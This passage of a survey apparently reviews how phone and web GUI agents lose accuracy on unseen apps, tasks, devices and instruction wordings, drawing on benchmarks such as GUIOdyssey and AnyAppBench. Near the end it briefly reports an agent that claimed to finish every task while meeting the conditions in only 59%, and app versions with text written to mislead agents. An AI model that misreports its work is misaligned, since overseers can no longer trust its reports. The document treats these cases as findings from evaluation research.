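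The gap might have been larger if Mind2Web had held out travel instead of service and information, simply because travel tasks seem to be harder. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) tested the model Qwen3-8B on Mind2Web without training it on the dataset, and found travel tasks the hardest and shopping tasks the easiest.

### New apps, tasks and devices on phones

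*Android in the Wild* (2023) tests agents separately on Android versions, apps and websites, and instructions that were absent from their training. In one test, agents train on Android versions 10 to 12 and then run on version 13. Other tests use new apps and websites, or instructions with a new subject or verb. Researchers can therefore study the effect of a new app separately from that of a new kind of request.

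An in-domain score on Android in the Wild can be misleadingly high because many of its episodes share the same instruction. *GUI Odyssey* (Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dataset has 715,142 episodes but only 30,378 different instructions, or about 24 episodes per instruction. MoTIF, a smaller dataset, has 4,707 episodes in 125 apps and only 270 instructions. A random split of either dataset would usually put the same instruction in both the training and test sets.

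Yu and colleagues used all of GUIOdyssey as their unfamiliar dataset, but it also has its own unseen splits. The final version (Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2025, *GUIOdyssey*) has 8,334 episodes in 212 apps on six simulated devices. The tasks move between apps, for example from a web search in Chrome to a document in Google Docs, and average 15.3 steps.

According to its supplement, *GUIOdyssey* (2025) uses a random fifth of the episodes as its in-domain test. The unseen-task test holds out about one in seven "meta-tasks", and the unseen-device test consists of all 1,381 tablet episodes. For the unseen-app test, the researchers sorted the apps into 25 classes, chose a few of the least-used apps in each, and held out every episode that used one of them, about 15% of the total.

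Each test used a separately trained copy of the paper's model, OdysseyAgent, so the in-domain and unseen scores come from models with different training data, unlike in AndroidControl and Mind2Web. The copies for the unseen tests had slightly more training episodes than the in-domain copy, so their lower accuracy isn't due to a smaller training set.

| Test | Step accuracy | Gap | Whole tasks correct |
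|---|---|---|---|
| In domain | 75.8% | | 9.4% |
| Unseen apps | 63.0% | 12.8 | 7.7% |
| Unseen device (tablet) | 61.2% | 14.6 | 1.9% |
| Unseen tasks | 54.4% | 21.4 | 0.1% |

The gap on unseen apps is close to AndroidControl's, but it probably understates the effect of a new app, because an episode that opens one held-out app may spend many of its steps in Chrome or another app from the training data.

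Unseen tasks had by far the largest gap. But in AndroidControl, new tasks in familiar apps seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly, and an experiment in the *GUIOdyssey* supplement is consistent with this. After training on 50,000 AndroidControl steps, OdysseyAgent got 60.4% of steps right in domain, 50.0% in unseen apps and 72.1% on unseen tasks. The unseen-app score is very uncertain because the published percentages fit a total of only 104 steps.

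The way GUIOdyssey's instructions were written may explain the difference. They came from templates such as "Listen to {item} for beginners and create a to-do list", which were filled with different items and apps and then reworded by GPT-4. A random split puts versions of one template in both training and test, so the copy of the agent tested in-domain has often trained on the whole sequence of apps. On a new meta-task the agent lacks this advantage, and it has more to work out in a 15-step task across several apps than in a five-step task in one app.

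Results from prompted models are mixed on whether the unseen tasks are harder in themselves. In the 2024 version of the dataset, GPT-4V matched 18.8% of in-domain actions and 12.0% of actions on unseen tasks, with about 500 samples per test. This is a relative drop of about a third, compared with a quarter for the fine-tuned OdysseyAgent (from 74.3% to 55.8%), so the unseen tasks may be harder for any model. Gemini Pro Vision's accuracy rose from 3.3% to 4.6%, but scores this close to zero are weak evidence about difficulty.

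The device result depends almost entirely on the type of screen. The researchers also held out each of the other five devices in turn:

| Device kept out of training | Step accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pixel 7 Pro | 75.9% |
| Pixel 8 Pro | 74.7% |
| Medium phone | 73.1% |
| Small phone | 71.7% |
| Pixel Fold | 67.7% |
| Pixel Tablet | 61.2% |

On an unfamiliar phone of ordinary size, the agent did almost as well as its in-domain score of 75.8%. The *GUIOdyssey* supplement attributes the tablet result to apps being laid out differently on tablets, and suggests that screen resolution is the problem on the small phone and the foldable one.

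Low-level instructions reduced the gap here, as they did on AndroidControl. OdysseyAgent got 86.9% of steps right in domain and averaged 82.4% over all four tests. This implies about 81% on the three unseen tests, a gap of about 6 points, compared with 16 points for high-level instructions. GPT-4o wrote these low-level instructions after seeing the recorded action, so they revealed the correct action.

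### Results from 2025 and 2026

Accuracy has risen since these datasets appeared, but there is little evidence that the gap between familiar and held-out tests has shrunk. Adding written explanations of each screen and decision to OdysseyAgent's training raised its accuracy on all four tests. The gap narrowed from 14.6 to 11.6 points on the tablet and from 12.8 to 12.4 in unseen apps, but widened from 21.4 to 22.1 on unseen tasks.

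GUIOdyssey's gaps were smaller in 2024, at 11.6 points for apps, 6.0 for devices and 18.5 for tasks. GUIOdyssey later added episodes, enlarged the random training split from three quarters to four fifths of the data, and changed its method for judging clicks, so the larger gaps don't mean that agents became worse at generalising.

*Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025) added a model that scores possible actions before the agent takes one. Step accuracy on Mind2Web rose by 1.3 points on the cross-task set, 4.1 on new websites and 0.3 in new domains. The gap relative to the cross-task set therefore shrank by 2.8 points on new websites but grew by 1 point in new domains.

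*Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws each candidate action on the screenshot and uses a separate model to estimate how likely it is to be right. In the main results, the average across the three Multimodal-Mind2Web tests rose from 47.8% to 53.5% for the model GUI-R1-7B, whereas the fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL averaged 44.5% in 2024. Unless GUI-R1-7B got more than 80% right on the cross-task set, it beat Flan-T5-XL on the two unseen sets combined. The average doesn't show whether the gap between the sets changed.

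Other recent papers have changed the test. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), for example, uses the three Multimodal-Mind2Web sets but shows the agent only part of each page. That part always includes the correct element and has at most 64 elements to choose from. The main test excludes 372 steps, about 6%, because their correct element can't be shown. An agent that does well on this test might still fail to find the correct element on a full page with 600 elements.

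Researchers now often ignore GUIOdyssey's unseen splits. *SE-GA* tests on 500 randomly sampled episodes, and Fan and colleagues test on 2,000 random steps. Yu and colleagues report only one score for the whole dataset. If an agent has trained on similar data, such scores combine results on familiar and unfamiliar apps, tasks and devices.

### The gaps side by side

The table includes Li and colleagues' result for unseen apps in AndroidControl for comparison. All scores are for high-level instructions.

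| Dataset | Held out | Model | In domain | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | 64 apps | PaLM 2S, fine-tuned | 70.8% | 58.5% | 12.3 |
| Mind2Web | 10 websites | Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 52.0% | 38.9% | 13.1 |
| Mind2Web | 2 top-level domains | Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 52.0% | 39.6% | 12.4 |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web | 10 websites | Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 41.1% | 12.4 |
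| Multimodal-Mind2Web | 2 top-level domains | Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 38.9% | 14.6 |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web | 10 websites | GPT-4V, prompted | 40.2% | 32.4% | 7.8 |
| Multimodal-Mind2Web | 2 top-level domains | GPT-4V, prompted | 40.2% | 36.8% | 3.4 |
| GUIOdyssey (2024) | Tasks | GPT-4V, prompted | 18.8% | 12.0% | 6.8 |
| GUIOdyssey (2024) | Apps | OdysseyAgent, fine-tuned | 74.3% | 62.6% | 11.6 |
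| GUIOdyssey (2025) | Apps | OdysseyAgent, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 63.0% | 12.8 |
| GUIOdyssey (2025) | Tablet | OdysseyAgent, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 61.2% | 14.6 |
| GUIOdyssey (2025) | Tasks | OdysseyAgent, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 54.4% | 21.4 |

Scores and gaps from different datasets shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the datasets use different rules for a correct action. Mind2Web requires the agent to choose an acceptable element, and AndroidControl requires a click inside the target's bounding box. The 2024 version of GUIOdyssey accepts any click within 14% of the screen from the recorded one. If near misses are more common in unfamiliar apps, this rule will make the gap look smaller than a stricter one would.

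The datasets also average their scores differently. AndroidControl weights every step equally, Mind2Web weights every task equally, and the 2024 in-domain score for GUIOdyssey is the average of six task categories. The similar gaps of 12 to 13 points for new apps and websites are therefore partly a coincidence, and a new app in another dataset could lower an agent's score by much more or much less.

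## New wordings and new tasks in familiar apps

GUIOdyssey's unseen-task test used new tasks, but an instruction can also be unseen only because its wording is new. "Turn on Wi-Fi" and "Enable Wi-Fi", examples from *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* (2026), express the same goal. "Forget the office Wi-Fi network" is a different task in the same Settings app. An agent that fails on a new wording has misinterpreted the instruction, but one that fails on a new task may just be unable to find the option in the app.

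### How to test each one

To test how an agent handles new wording, the tester rewrites the instruction but keeps the goal, the app and the starting state the same. The new instruction must carry the same information as the original. *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject* gives the example of "my usual item", which is not an equivalent paraphrase when the agent can't tell which item the user means.

The tester must also know which wordings the agent trained on. Lv and colleagues control this in their simulated tool tests, which include colloquial requests, rhetorical questions and instructions surrounded by irrelevant background. But they group rephrased requests with requests that leave out names, so a low score could come from either the wording or the missing information.

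Each wording needs several runs, because results vary even when nothing changes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports ten attempts at each OSWorld task by an agent based on GPT-5. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time, so for about 42% the outcome differed between identical runs. A tester who ran each wording once would see many tasks switch between success and failure for reasons unrelated to the wording.

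Comparing the two versions task by task makes the effect easier to detect. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores tasks with the same result in both versions. If the agent reliably solves *b* tasks only with the new wording and *c* tasks only with the old one, the test statistic is

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the wording had no effect, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. When 40 tasks change outcome, the statistic is 10 if 30 are gains and 10 are losses, but 0.4 if 22 are gains and 18 are losses.

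Testing an agent on new tasks means holding out some task templates from apps that also appear in training. An agent might learn to create and edit contacts, for example, and then have to delete one. The tester compares its score on the held-out templates with its score on new instances of the templates it trained on. Deleting may be easier than creating for any agent, so the tester should rotate the held-out templates or also run an agent that trained on none of the templates.

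The held-out templates shouldn't closely resemble the training ones, which is hard to ensure in AndroidWorld. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared each AndroidWorld instruction with the other one closest to it in meaning and found a median similarity of about 0.75, where 1 is the maximum. For the 45 instructions in a new test suite, the median similarity to the closest AndroidWorld instruction was about 0.45. A randomly held-out AndroidWorld template would often have a close match in the training set, so it would be stricter to hold out a whole group of similar templates, such as every template that deletes something.

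The recorded datasets don't show conclusively how much accuracy agents lose on new tasks in familiar apps. AndroidControl's estimate of almost no loss is based on only 103 episodes, and GUIOdyssey's 21-point gap comes from tasks that move between apps.

### Different values in the same template

A familiar template can still produce an unfamiliar task. Rawles and colleagues ran their agent M3A, based on GPT-4 Turbo, on all of AndroidWorld with three random seeds. Each seed fills the templates with different values and changes the data in the apps. M3A completed 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% of the tasks. These totals alone don't show that the values matter, because their standard deviation is 3.7 points, and with 116 tasks chance could produce a standard deviation of up to about 4.2 points.

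In a second, more informative experiment, Rawles and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of five tasks: editing a note, adding an expense, deleting a calendar event, deleting a file and counting sports activities. They used either the same seed every time or different seeds. M3A failed at adding the expense and editing the note with the same seed, but succeeded fairly often at both with different seeds. The differences were statistically significant.

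The expense app shows its categories in a row that scrolls sideways. M3A could choose "Housing" or "Social", which were visible without scrolling, but it never scrolled to reach "Food". In the note task, one of the blanks in the template sets the operation. With some seeds, the agent must add text at the top of the note. With others, it must replace all the text, which requires a long press, a selection and a deletion before typing. Most people would call these different tasks, but AndroidWorld counts them as one template.

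Current agents may well find the hidden categories. The experiment still matters for test design because a tester who changes the wording and the seed together can't tell which one affected the result.

### The same goal with more or fewer directions

GraceBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, gives each task a concise and a detailed instruction. The pairs come close to testing wording alone, though the detailed version also adds a working route to the goal. The eleven models completed 35.2% of the tasks with concise instructions and 34.4% with detailed ones, a difference of 0.9 points (95% interval −1.9 to 3.7). The detailed instructions did reduce the share of steps that left the valid routes by about 5 points.

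The average does not show how many individual results differed between the two versions. In 229 of 1,859 pairs of runs, the model succeeded only with the concise instruction, and in 213 it succeeded only with the detailed one. Each model attempted each version once, so chance may explain many of these differences.

The results for single models are also uncertain. With concise instructions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 10.1 points lower and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored 7.1 points higher, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.9% with both versions of the instructions. If about 24% of a model's results change between versions, as they did overall, the margin of error for one model is about 7 points. With eleven models, one difference larger than that could still be due to chance.

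*GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports a similar result on computers. Adding menu paths, the order of actions and exact object names to 176 instructions raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 59.7% to 60.2%, a gain of one task. Average running time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. Having to work out the steps from a clear goal seems to slow these agents down more than it lowers their success rate.

### Instructions that leave something out

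Removing ambiguity makes more difference than adding directions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state the criteria for success explicitly, then ran three agents three times on each version:

| Model | Average success, original | Average success, clarified | Solved in all three runs, original | Solved in all three runs, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
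| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

With the clarified instructions, GPT-5 reliably solved a net 48 more tasks, Claude 22 more, and Kimi 9 more. The gains for GPT-5 and Claude were statistically significant, but Kimi's was not. The researchers took the clarifications from the grading scripts, so the new instructions gave the agents more information about what the grader would accept. The gains therefore measure how much ambiguity had hurt performance rather than the effect of a paraphrase.

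Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *AmbiBench* by removing information that the agent needs. Their 240 tasks in 25 apps have instructions at four levels of clarity. For example, a detailed instruction gives every step of ordering a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice, and a standard one gives the same order without the steps. An incomplete instruction names only the meal, and an ambiguous one is "Order a hamburger meal."

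AutoGLM, a model specialised for phones, completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Mobile-Agent-v2, which uses GPT-4o, also fell to zero on the ambiguous tasks. Neither agent asked the user any questions. Sun and colleagues had set every omitted detail to something other than the app's default, so an agent that accepted the defaults would fail. In ordinary use, the default is sometimes what the user wants, so the drop would be smaller.

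Fairy, an agent that can ask questions, completed 26.2% of the tasks with incomplete instructions. When the researchers disabled questions and reran the tasks it had completed, it failed them all. That is almost inevitable when the agent has no other way to learn the missing details.

Leaving details out of an instruction can even improve an agent's accuracy if the agent gets them later. In *SMAN-Bench*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) shortened 100 instructions and supplied the missing details through questions and answers tied to particular screens. Step accuracy was 1.3 to 9.2 points higher than with full instructions in all 12 combinations of model and agent software. They suggest that a full instruction distracts the agent with details irrelevant to the current screen.

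### Requests from older adults

Most of these instructions came from researchers. But for *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 about what they wanted help with on their phones, and collected 249 requests across 20 apps. More than three quarters of the requests had fewer than 20 characters. About 38% left out necessary details, 19% were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it," and only 18% were clear and explicit.

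Nine agents completed between 22.9% and 49.8% of the tasks, with Gemini-3-Flash the best. These scores don't isolate the effect of the language, because the tasks and apps differ from those in other benchmarks. Zhan and colleagues therefore rewrote 100 of the requests as concise commands and kept the tasks, apps and device states fixed. The table gives the number of tasks completed with the original and rewritten requests:

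| Type of request | Tasks | AutoGLM, original | AutoGLM, rewritten | Qwen3-VL-Flash, original | Qwen3-VL-Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and explicit | 18 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Hesitation or self-correction | 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Indirect | 19 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Unclear reference, such as "this number" | 13 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Missing details | 38 | 16 | 23 | 10 | 18 |
| All | 100 | 37 | 61 | 23 | 46 |

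The overall gains of 24 and 23 points (95% intervals of 14 to 34 and 12 to 34) are too large to be chance variation between tasks. But both agents also improved by 22 points on the requests that were already clear, almost as much as on the rest. If vagueness were the main problem, the gain on clear requests should have been smaller. There were only 18 of them, so this may be luck. It could also mean that the agents do better with anything phrased as a command, or that the rewriting added useful information even to clear requests. The main text mentions no repeated runs, which would help to rule out chance.

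AutoGLM's failures in live apps suggest that it has trouble understanding the user. Zhan and colleagues attributed 36 of the 63 failures to misread intentions or to attempts at something the agent couldn't do. In some cases, it treated an indirect request as a question to answer. Only two failures came mainly from misplaced taps or malformed actions.

ElderBench shows that these agents struggle with everyday requests from older adults, but it has no comparison group of younger people, who may also be vague when they talk to a phone.

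### When the phrasing and the apps change together

Researchers often fine-tune an agent on AndroidControl and test it on AndroidWorld, which changes both the phrasing and the apps. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (Papoudakis, Coste et al., 2025) describes AndroidControl's goals as quite wordy and AndroidWorld's as more imperative. The alarm request from AndroidControl, for example, includes the reason for the alarm, "to wake me up". A typical AndroidWorld template begins "Create a playlist in VLC" and then lists the title and files. Many AndroidWorld templates name the app, which should make the task easier for an agent that has never used that app.

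Papoudakis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on AndroidControl and ran it three times on 80 AndroidWorld tasks. It completed 22.1% of the tasks on average, ranging from 38.9% of the easy ones to 4.2% of the hard ones. Almost all the apps were new to it, and the tasks required a different mix of actions. Long presses make up 0.2% of AndroidControl's training set, but AndroidWorld tasks regularly require them, for instance to clear a text field. The researchers did not test the effects of phrasing, apps and actions separately, so the low score can't be attributed to any one of them.

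Other experiments suggest that new apps lower success more than new phrasing does, provided the instruction is complete. In GraceBench and *GUI vs. CLI*, success changed by less than a point when directions were added to the instructions or removed from them. In the live tests by Tran and colleagues, it fell by 11 points when agents pursued the same goals in other apps. AmbiBench shows that missing information can lower success more than either change.

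This comparison may understate the effect of phrasing on a small model fine-tuned on one style of instruction, because most of the models in GraceBench were general ones, which have seen far more varied language. Developers can also add new phrasings to the training data more easily than new apps. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent trained on requests ranging from step-by-step directions to colloquial speech. In one colloquial request, a user about to board a plane wants an English translation pack "just in case".

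Separating the effect of phrasing from the effect of new apps would take little new work for the AndroidControl agent. A tester could rewrite the 80 AndroidWorld goals in AndroidControl's style, keep the seeds and checking programs, and run both versions several times. Any consistent difference would come from the phrasing. Measuring the effect of the new apps would take more work, because the tester would also need live versions of apps from AndroidControl, with comparable tasks and a checker for each.

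## The same goal in a different app on a live phone

In AnyAppBench, a live test, Tran and colleagues gave phone agents the same goals in different apps. The average success rate fell from 38.7% to 27.3%, but the drop varied greatly between kinds of app.

### How the task stays the same

AnyAppBench covers ten categories, such as calendars, contacts, music and maps, with ten task templates in each. Of the 100 templates, 48 keep the intent of an AndroidWorld task and 52 are new, such as forwarding a message or adding a world clock. Every template runs in the app or apps that AndroidWorld uses for its category and in two to five others. In total, there are 11 original apps, 41 new ones and 520 pairs of task and app. The researchers chose all the apps before testing any agent, so they couldn't favour apps that agents found hard.

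The goal, the values, the starting state and the step limit are the same in every app. The agent receives a screenshot and a shortened accessibility tree, and it can tap, long-press, swipe, type, press a key or wait. A program then checks the outcome in the app's stored data, on the final screen, or both. For example, the program can read the stored alarms in two of the clock apps, but in the others it can check them only on the screen.

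The 13 agents range from a phone model with 4 billion parameters to Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.1. Two are hybrids in which Gemini or GPT-5.1 plans and a separate model finds the position to tap. Each agent attempted each pair three times.

### The size of the drop

The figures of 38.7% and 27.3% are for the 11 agents without a separate grounding model. The 95% interval for their 11.4-point drop is 9.1 to 14.1 points. With the two hybrids included, success fell from 43.6% to 31.4%. All 13 agents did worse in the new apps, both on the templates inherited from AndroidWorld and on the new ones. The table shows a selection:

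| Agent | Inherited templates, original apps | Inherited templates, new apps | New templates, original apps | New templates, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, hybrid | 73.8% | 61.0% | 82.0% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 25.1% | 22.5% | 32.8% | 21.9% |
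| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 21.7% | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 46.0% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 31.4% |

The average drop is 13.3 points on inherited templates and 13.8 on new ones, so the tasks the researchers wrote can't be the sole cause. UI Voyager-4B, however, lost 25.3 points on inherited templates but only 4.1 on new ones, which suggests that much of its AndroidWorld skill depends on having a known task in a known app.

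Tran and colleagues stress that the agents with the highest scores lose the most. This is partly because low-scoring agents have fewer points to lose. An agent that starts at 21.7% can't lose 29 points, as Gemini-3.1-Pro did on inherited templates, where its failure rate rose from 19% to 48%. The share of its original success rate that each agent kept shows no consistent pattern. On inherited templates, Gemini kept 64% and UI-Venus-7B kept 90%, but on new templates Gemini kept 75% and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B only 47%.

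The published per-app scores make it possible to compare the categories. The next table averages them over all 13 agents, with every template counting equally:

| Category | Original app or apps | New apps, average | New apps, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do lists | 40% | 27% | 23–33% |
| Notes | 38% | 25% | 18–34% |
| Finance | 33% | 20% | 14–24% |
| Music | 34% | 20% | 12–29% |
| Calendars | 32% | 19% | 11–37% |
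| Text messages | 74% | 65% | 59–71% |
| File managers | 48% | 45% | 32–57% |
| Maps | 33% | 36% | 34–38% |
| Contacts | 70% | 31% | 14–49% |
| Clocks | 83% | 53% | 31–68% |

Agents' performance dropped most in contacts apps, but they did slightly better in the new map apps than in the original one. They also completed a larger share of tasks in the new notes app NotallyX (34%) than in Markor (27%), an original app from AndroidWorld.

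In the clock row, Google Clock is assumed to be the original app, as in two of the paper's tables. A third table lists the original as Clock, where the agents completed only 42% of tasks. The overall drop calculated from the per-app scores is about 15 points if Google Clock is the original and about 10 if Clock is.

The per-app scores also don't reproduce the nearly equal success rates on inherited and new templates in the original apps. They give 52–55% on inherited templates and 32–37% on new ones. This may be because the paper's two lists of templates differ on which ones came from AndroidWorld (editing a transaction is inherited in one and new in the other). Success still drops in both groups, by 12 to 15 points on inherited templates and 7 to 13 on new ones.

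The published interval is probably too narrow for predicting results on other apps, because it comes from resampling individual combinations of agent, app and task, and results within one app tend to be correlated. Treating the ten category differences as the sample gives an interval of roughly 6 to 23 points if Google Clock is the original app. If Clock is the original, the interval is about −1 to 20, which just includes zero.

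### Saving a contact

In one task, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact for Jack White with a given phone number and mark it as a favourite. In Google Contacts, the original app, it filled in the fields, saved the contact and tapped the star. In Right Contact, a new app, it entered the name and number, the part that most resembles Google Contacts, but never finished saving the contact and marking it as a favourite, so the checker recorded a failure.

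This failure wasn't typical of GPT-5.1, which succeeded in about 70% of its runs in Right Contact, compared with 90% in Google Contacts. Weaker agents' success rates fell much further. UI Voyager-4B, for example, succeeded in 70% of its runs in Google Contacts but in none of its runs in Right Contact.

### Giving the agent a list of sub-goals

An agent might fail in a new app because it hasn't worked out which steps the task needs. To test this, the researchers had Gemini-3.1-Pro write a short list of sub-goals from the instruction alone, without seeing the app. For the Jack White task, the list might be: open a new contact, enter the name and number, save, and mark the contact as a favourite. The agent got the same list whichever app it was using. Five smaller agents attempted each task twice with the list and twice without.

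| Categories | Without sub-goals | With sub-goals | Change, original apps | Change, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages, files, maps, contacts, clocks | 37.8% | 40.9% | +6.2 | +2.3 |
| To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars | 18.3% | 14.8% | −6.3 | −2.8 |

With the list, the agents' overall completion rate rose by 3.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.1) in the upper row's categories and fell by 3.5 points (2.0 to 5.0) in the lower row's. Over all 5,165 pairs of runs, the agents completed 29 fewer tasks with the list than without it, a loss of 0.6 points.

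The sub-goals didn't close the gap between original and new apps. In the upper row it widened from 14.9 to 18.8 points, though the interval for that change includes zero. In the lower row it narrowed, but only because success fell in both groups of apps and fell more in the original ones. Effects differed even between apps in the same category. Success rose from 48% to 70% in Google Contacts and fell from 35% to 20% in Simple Contacts Pro SE. These results apply to the sub-goal lists Gemini wrote, some of which may have been incomplete or wrong.

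Without sub-goals, the five agents completed 10% of the to-do tasks in this experiment, but just over 30% in the main test, based on its per-app scores. The difference is unexplained, though it may be because the lower-row categories ran on separate infrastructure. The comparison with and without sub-goals is still fair, because both halves used the same set-up. But if a change of set-up can move scores by 20 points, success in original and new apps should be compared only within one experiment.

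### Labels for the failed runs

Checkers record whether a run failed but not why. Tran and colleagues therefore had two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B, assign one of six labels to each of about 4,500 failed runs. "Planning" means a wrong or missing step, and "grounding" means a sensible step carried out on the wrong control. The other four labels are a mixture of these two, a fault in the agent's software, a suspected fault in the app or checker, and unknown.

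The two judges chose the same label in only 25.9% of cases. Gemini blamed planning for most failures, while Qwen mostly blamed grounding or the agent's software. People also labelled 559 failures, which allows a comparison using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini matched the human label in 45.1% of cases. Chance would give about 24%, so its kappa is 0.28. Qwen matched in 36.4% of cases, with a kappa of 0.13. Merging the labels into two groups, one for planning and grounding and one for everything else, raises agreement to 75.3% for Gemini and 68.6% for Qwen, but the kappas remain modest, at 0.35 and 0.22.

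The judges are too unreliable for small differences between the original and new apps to mean much. Gemini attributed 11.3% of failures to the agent's software in the original apps and 18.3% in the new ones. Qwen attributed 42.2% of failures to grounding in the original apps and 46.7% in the new ones. The human labels, 151 for planning and 194 for grounding, are better evidence, but only one person labelled each run, so it is unknown how often two people would agree.

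### Other possible reasons for the drop

All 13 agents scored lower in the new apps, which could be because the apps were unfamiliar or because they are harder for anyone to use, even though a person could finish every task in them. Recording how long people take and how often they make mistakes would help to separate difficult apps from unfamiliar ones.

Training exposure is also unknown, and an agent may have practised on some of the 41 new apps as well as the original ones.

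Checker errors could also contribute to the drop. Of the 559 failures that people labelled, 62 showed signs of a fault in the app, the phone emulator or the checker. If all 62 were in new apps and the agent had really succeeded in each, about 13.5% of failures in new apps would be false. That would account for roughly 9 of the 12.2 points that the 13 agents lost. This is an extreme case, because the original apps must have such faults too. Also, in five categories, the researchers inspected the cases that the AI judge had flagged and re-ran those with confirmed technical faults.

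Some zero scores look more like technical problems than a lack of skill. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.1 each failed all 30 runs in the clock app Chrono, while the much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B completed 60% and the Gemini hybrid 93%. Because Chrono is one of 41 new apps, correcting this would raise Gemini's new-app average by only about two points.

The published results also include no Claude model and no model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. Newer models would probably score higher in both groups of apps, but it is unknown whether the gap between the groups would be smaller.

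### Live substitution and offline splits

AnyAppBench sets the same tasks in every app, so differences between tasks can't explain the lower scores in new apps, though they might in AndroidControl's unseen splits. It also accepts any route to the goal, whereas an offline test can accept only some routes. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), for example, does this by recording several branches.

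The advantage of AndroidControl's splits is that researchers control the fine-tuning. AnyAppBench tests finished agents, so it can measure how much success falls when the app changes, but not how much of that fall comes from any particular training.

### Live tests that change only part of an app

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the same apps while changing how the apps look or what they contain. The researchers wrote six simple browser apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a map, and ran seven agents on 15 short tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list. The apps come in eight versions, including ones with a dark theme, a hard-to-read font, German text and misleading descriptions. Kimi-VL-3B, a small model, averaged 63% success in the app version where it did best and 4% where it did worst. On the task of sending a message, Claude 4 Sonnet's success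 ranged from 75% to 20% across versions, and GPT-4o's from 42% to 0%.

The difference between the best and worst of eight versions is larger than the typical difference between two versions. With 15 tasks and three runs of each, chance alone could produce a spread of around 20 points for an agent that succeeds about half the time. Kimi's spread of 59 points is well beyond that, but its worst versions were in German or contained text written to mislead it. One had a banner saying that the task was already complete, which is rare in an unfamiliar app. The dark theme clearly hurt UI-TARS, which works from screenshots alone, but the other agents didn't show the same pattern.

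In *VenusBench-Mobile*, Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 phone tasks in five forms: the original, a Chinese translation, a reworded instruction, a dark theme and a tablet in landscape mode. Even the strongest agents completed almost none of the tasks in all five forms. The tablet layout lowered success the most, which agrees with the GUIOdyssey results. The near-zero figure measures consistency across the forms and shouldn't be read as the success rate in a new layout. The tasks are hard even in their original form, and an agent with an independent 30% chance on each form would complete all five only 0.2% of the time, even if the changes had no effect.

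Unlike AnyAppBench, the older test *B-MoCA* controlled what agents were trained on. Lee, Min and colleagues (2024) created 45 phone set-ups with different icon positions, icon sizes, wallpapers, languages and devices. They collected 210 demonstrations in 35 of the set-ups and tested agents in the other ten. Agents built on a small vision model and trained on these demonstrations averaged at least 40% but under 60% on six harder tasks. The apps were the same in training and testing, though a change of device or language could alter them. For example, the clock app's time picker was round in one set-up and rectangular in another.

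Another user's data can also make a known app unfamiliar. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* filled ten simulated apps with content for ten invented users and gave six agents the same kinds of request for each. Average success ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users. When the target was the same for everyone, the range was 6.9 points, which could be due to chance, since a range of about 8 points would be unsurprising with 360 runs per user. The range was 13.6 points when the target came from the user's own content, so personal content probably does affect success. In many of the failures, the agent chose a similar item from the user's list, such as a post with nearly the same title, before scrolling far enough to see the right one.

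On websites, testers can change even less at a time. *TimeWarp* (2026) keeps the tasks and data of a wiki, a news site and a shop fixed across six versions that imitate web design from different eras. *WebPageBench* (2026) replaces a single control with another that does the same job, and leaves the instruction and success conditions unchanged. It has 65 basic scenarios and 87 such variants. Testers can trace a drop in success between two variants to one control, which they can't do when a whole app changes. The benchmark checks success from a log of what happened on the site rather than from the agent's own report. One agent reported finishing every task but met the conditions in only 59% of them.

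## Explanations proposed for the loss of accuracy

Researchers have suggested five reasons why agents are less accurate in unfamiliar apps: the agent can't find the controls, it doesn't know how the app works, it relies on memorised cues, fine-tuning has damaged its earlier knowledge, or it has trained on too few apps. Several of these can be true of the same agent. A test that swaps one control for another can show where an agent fails, but it can't show which of these reasons is responsible.

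### Trouble finding the controls

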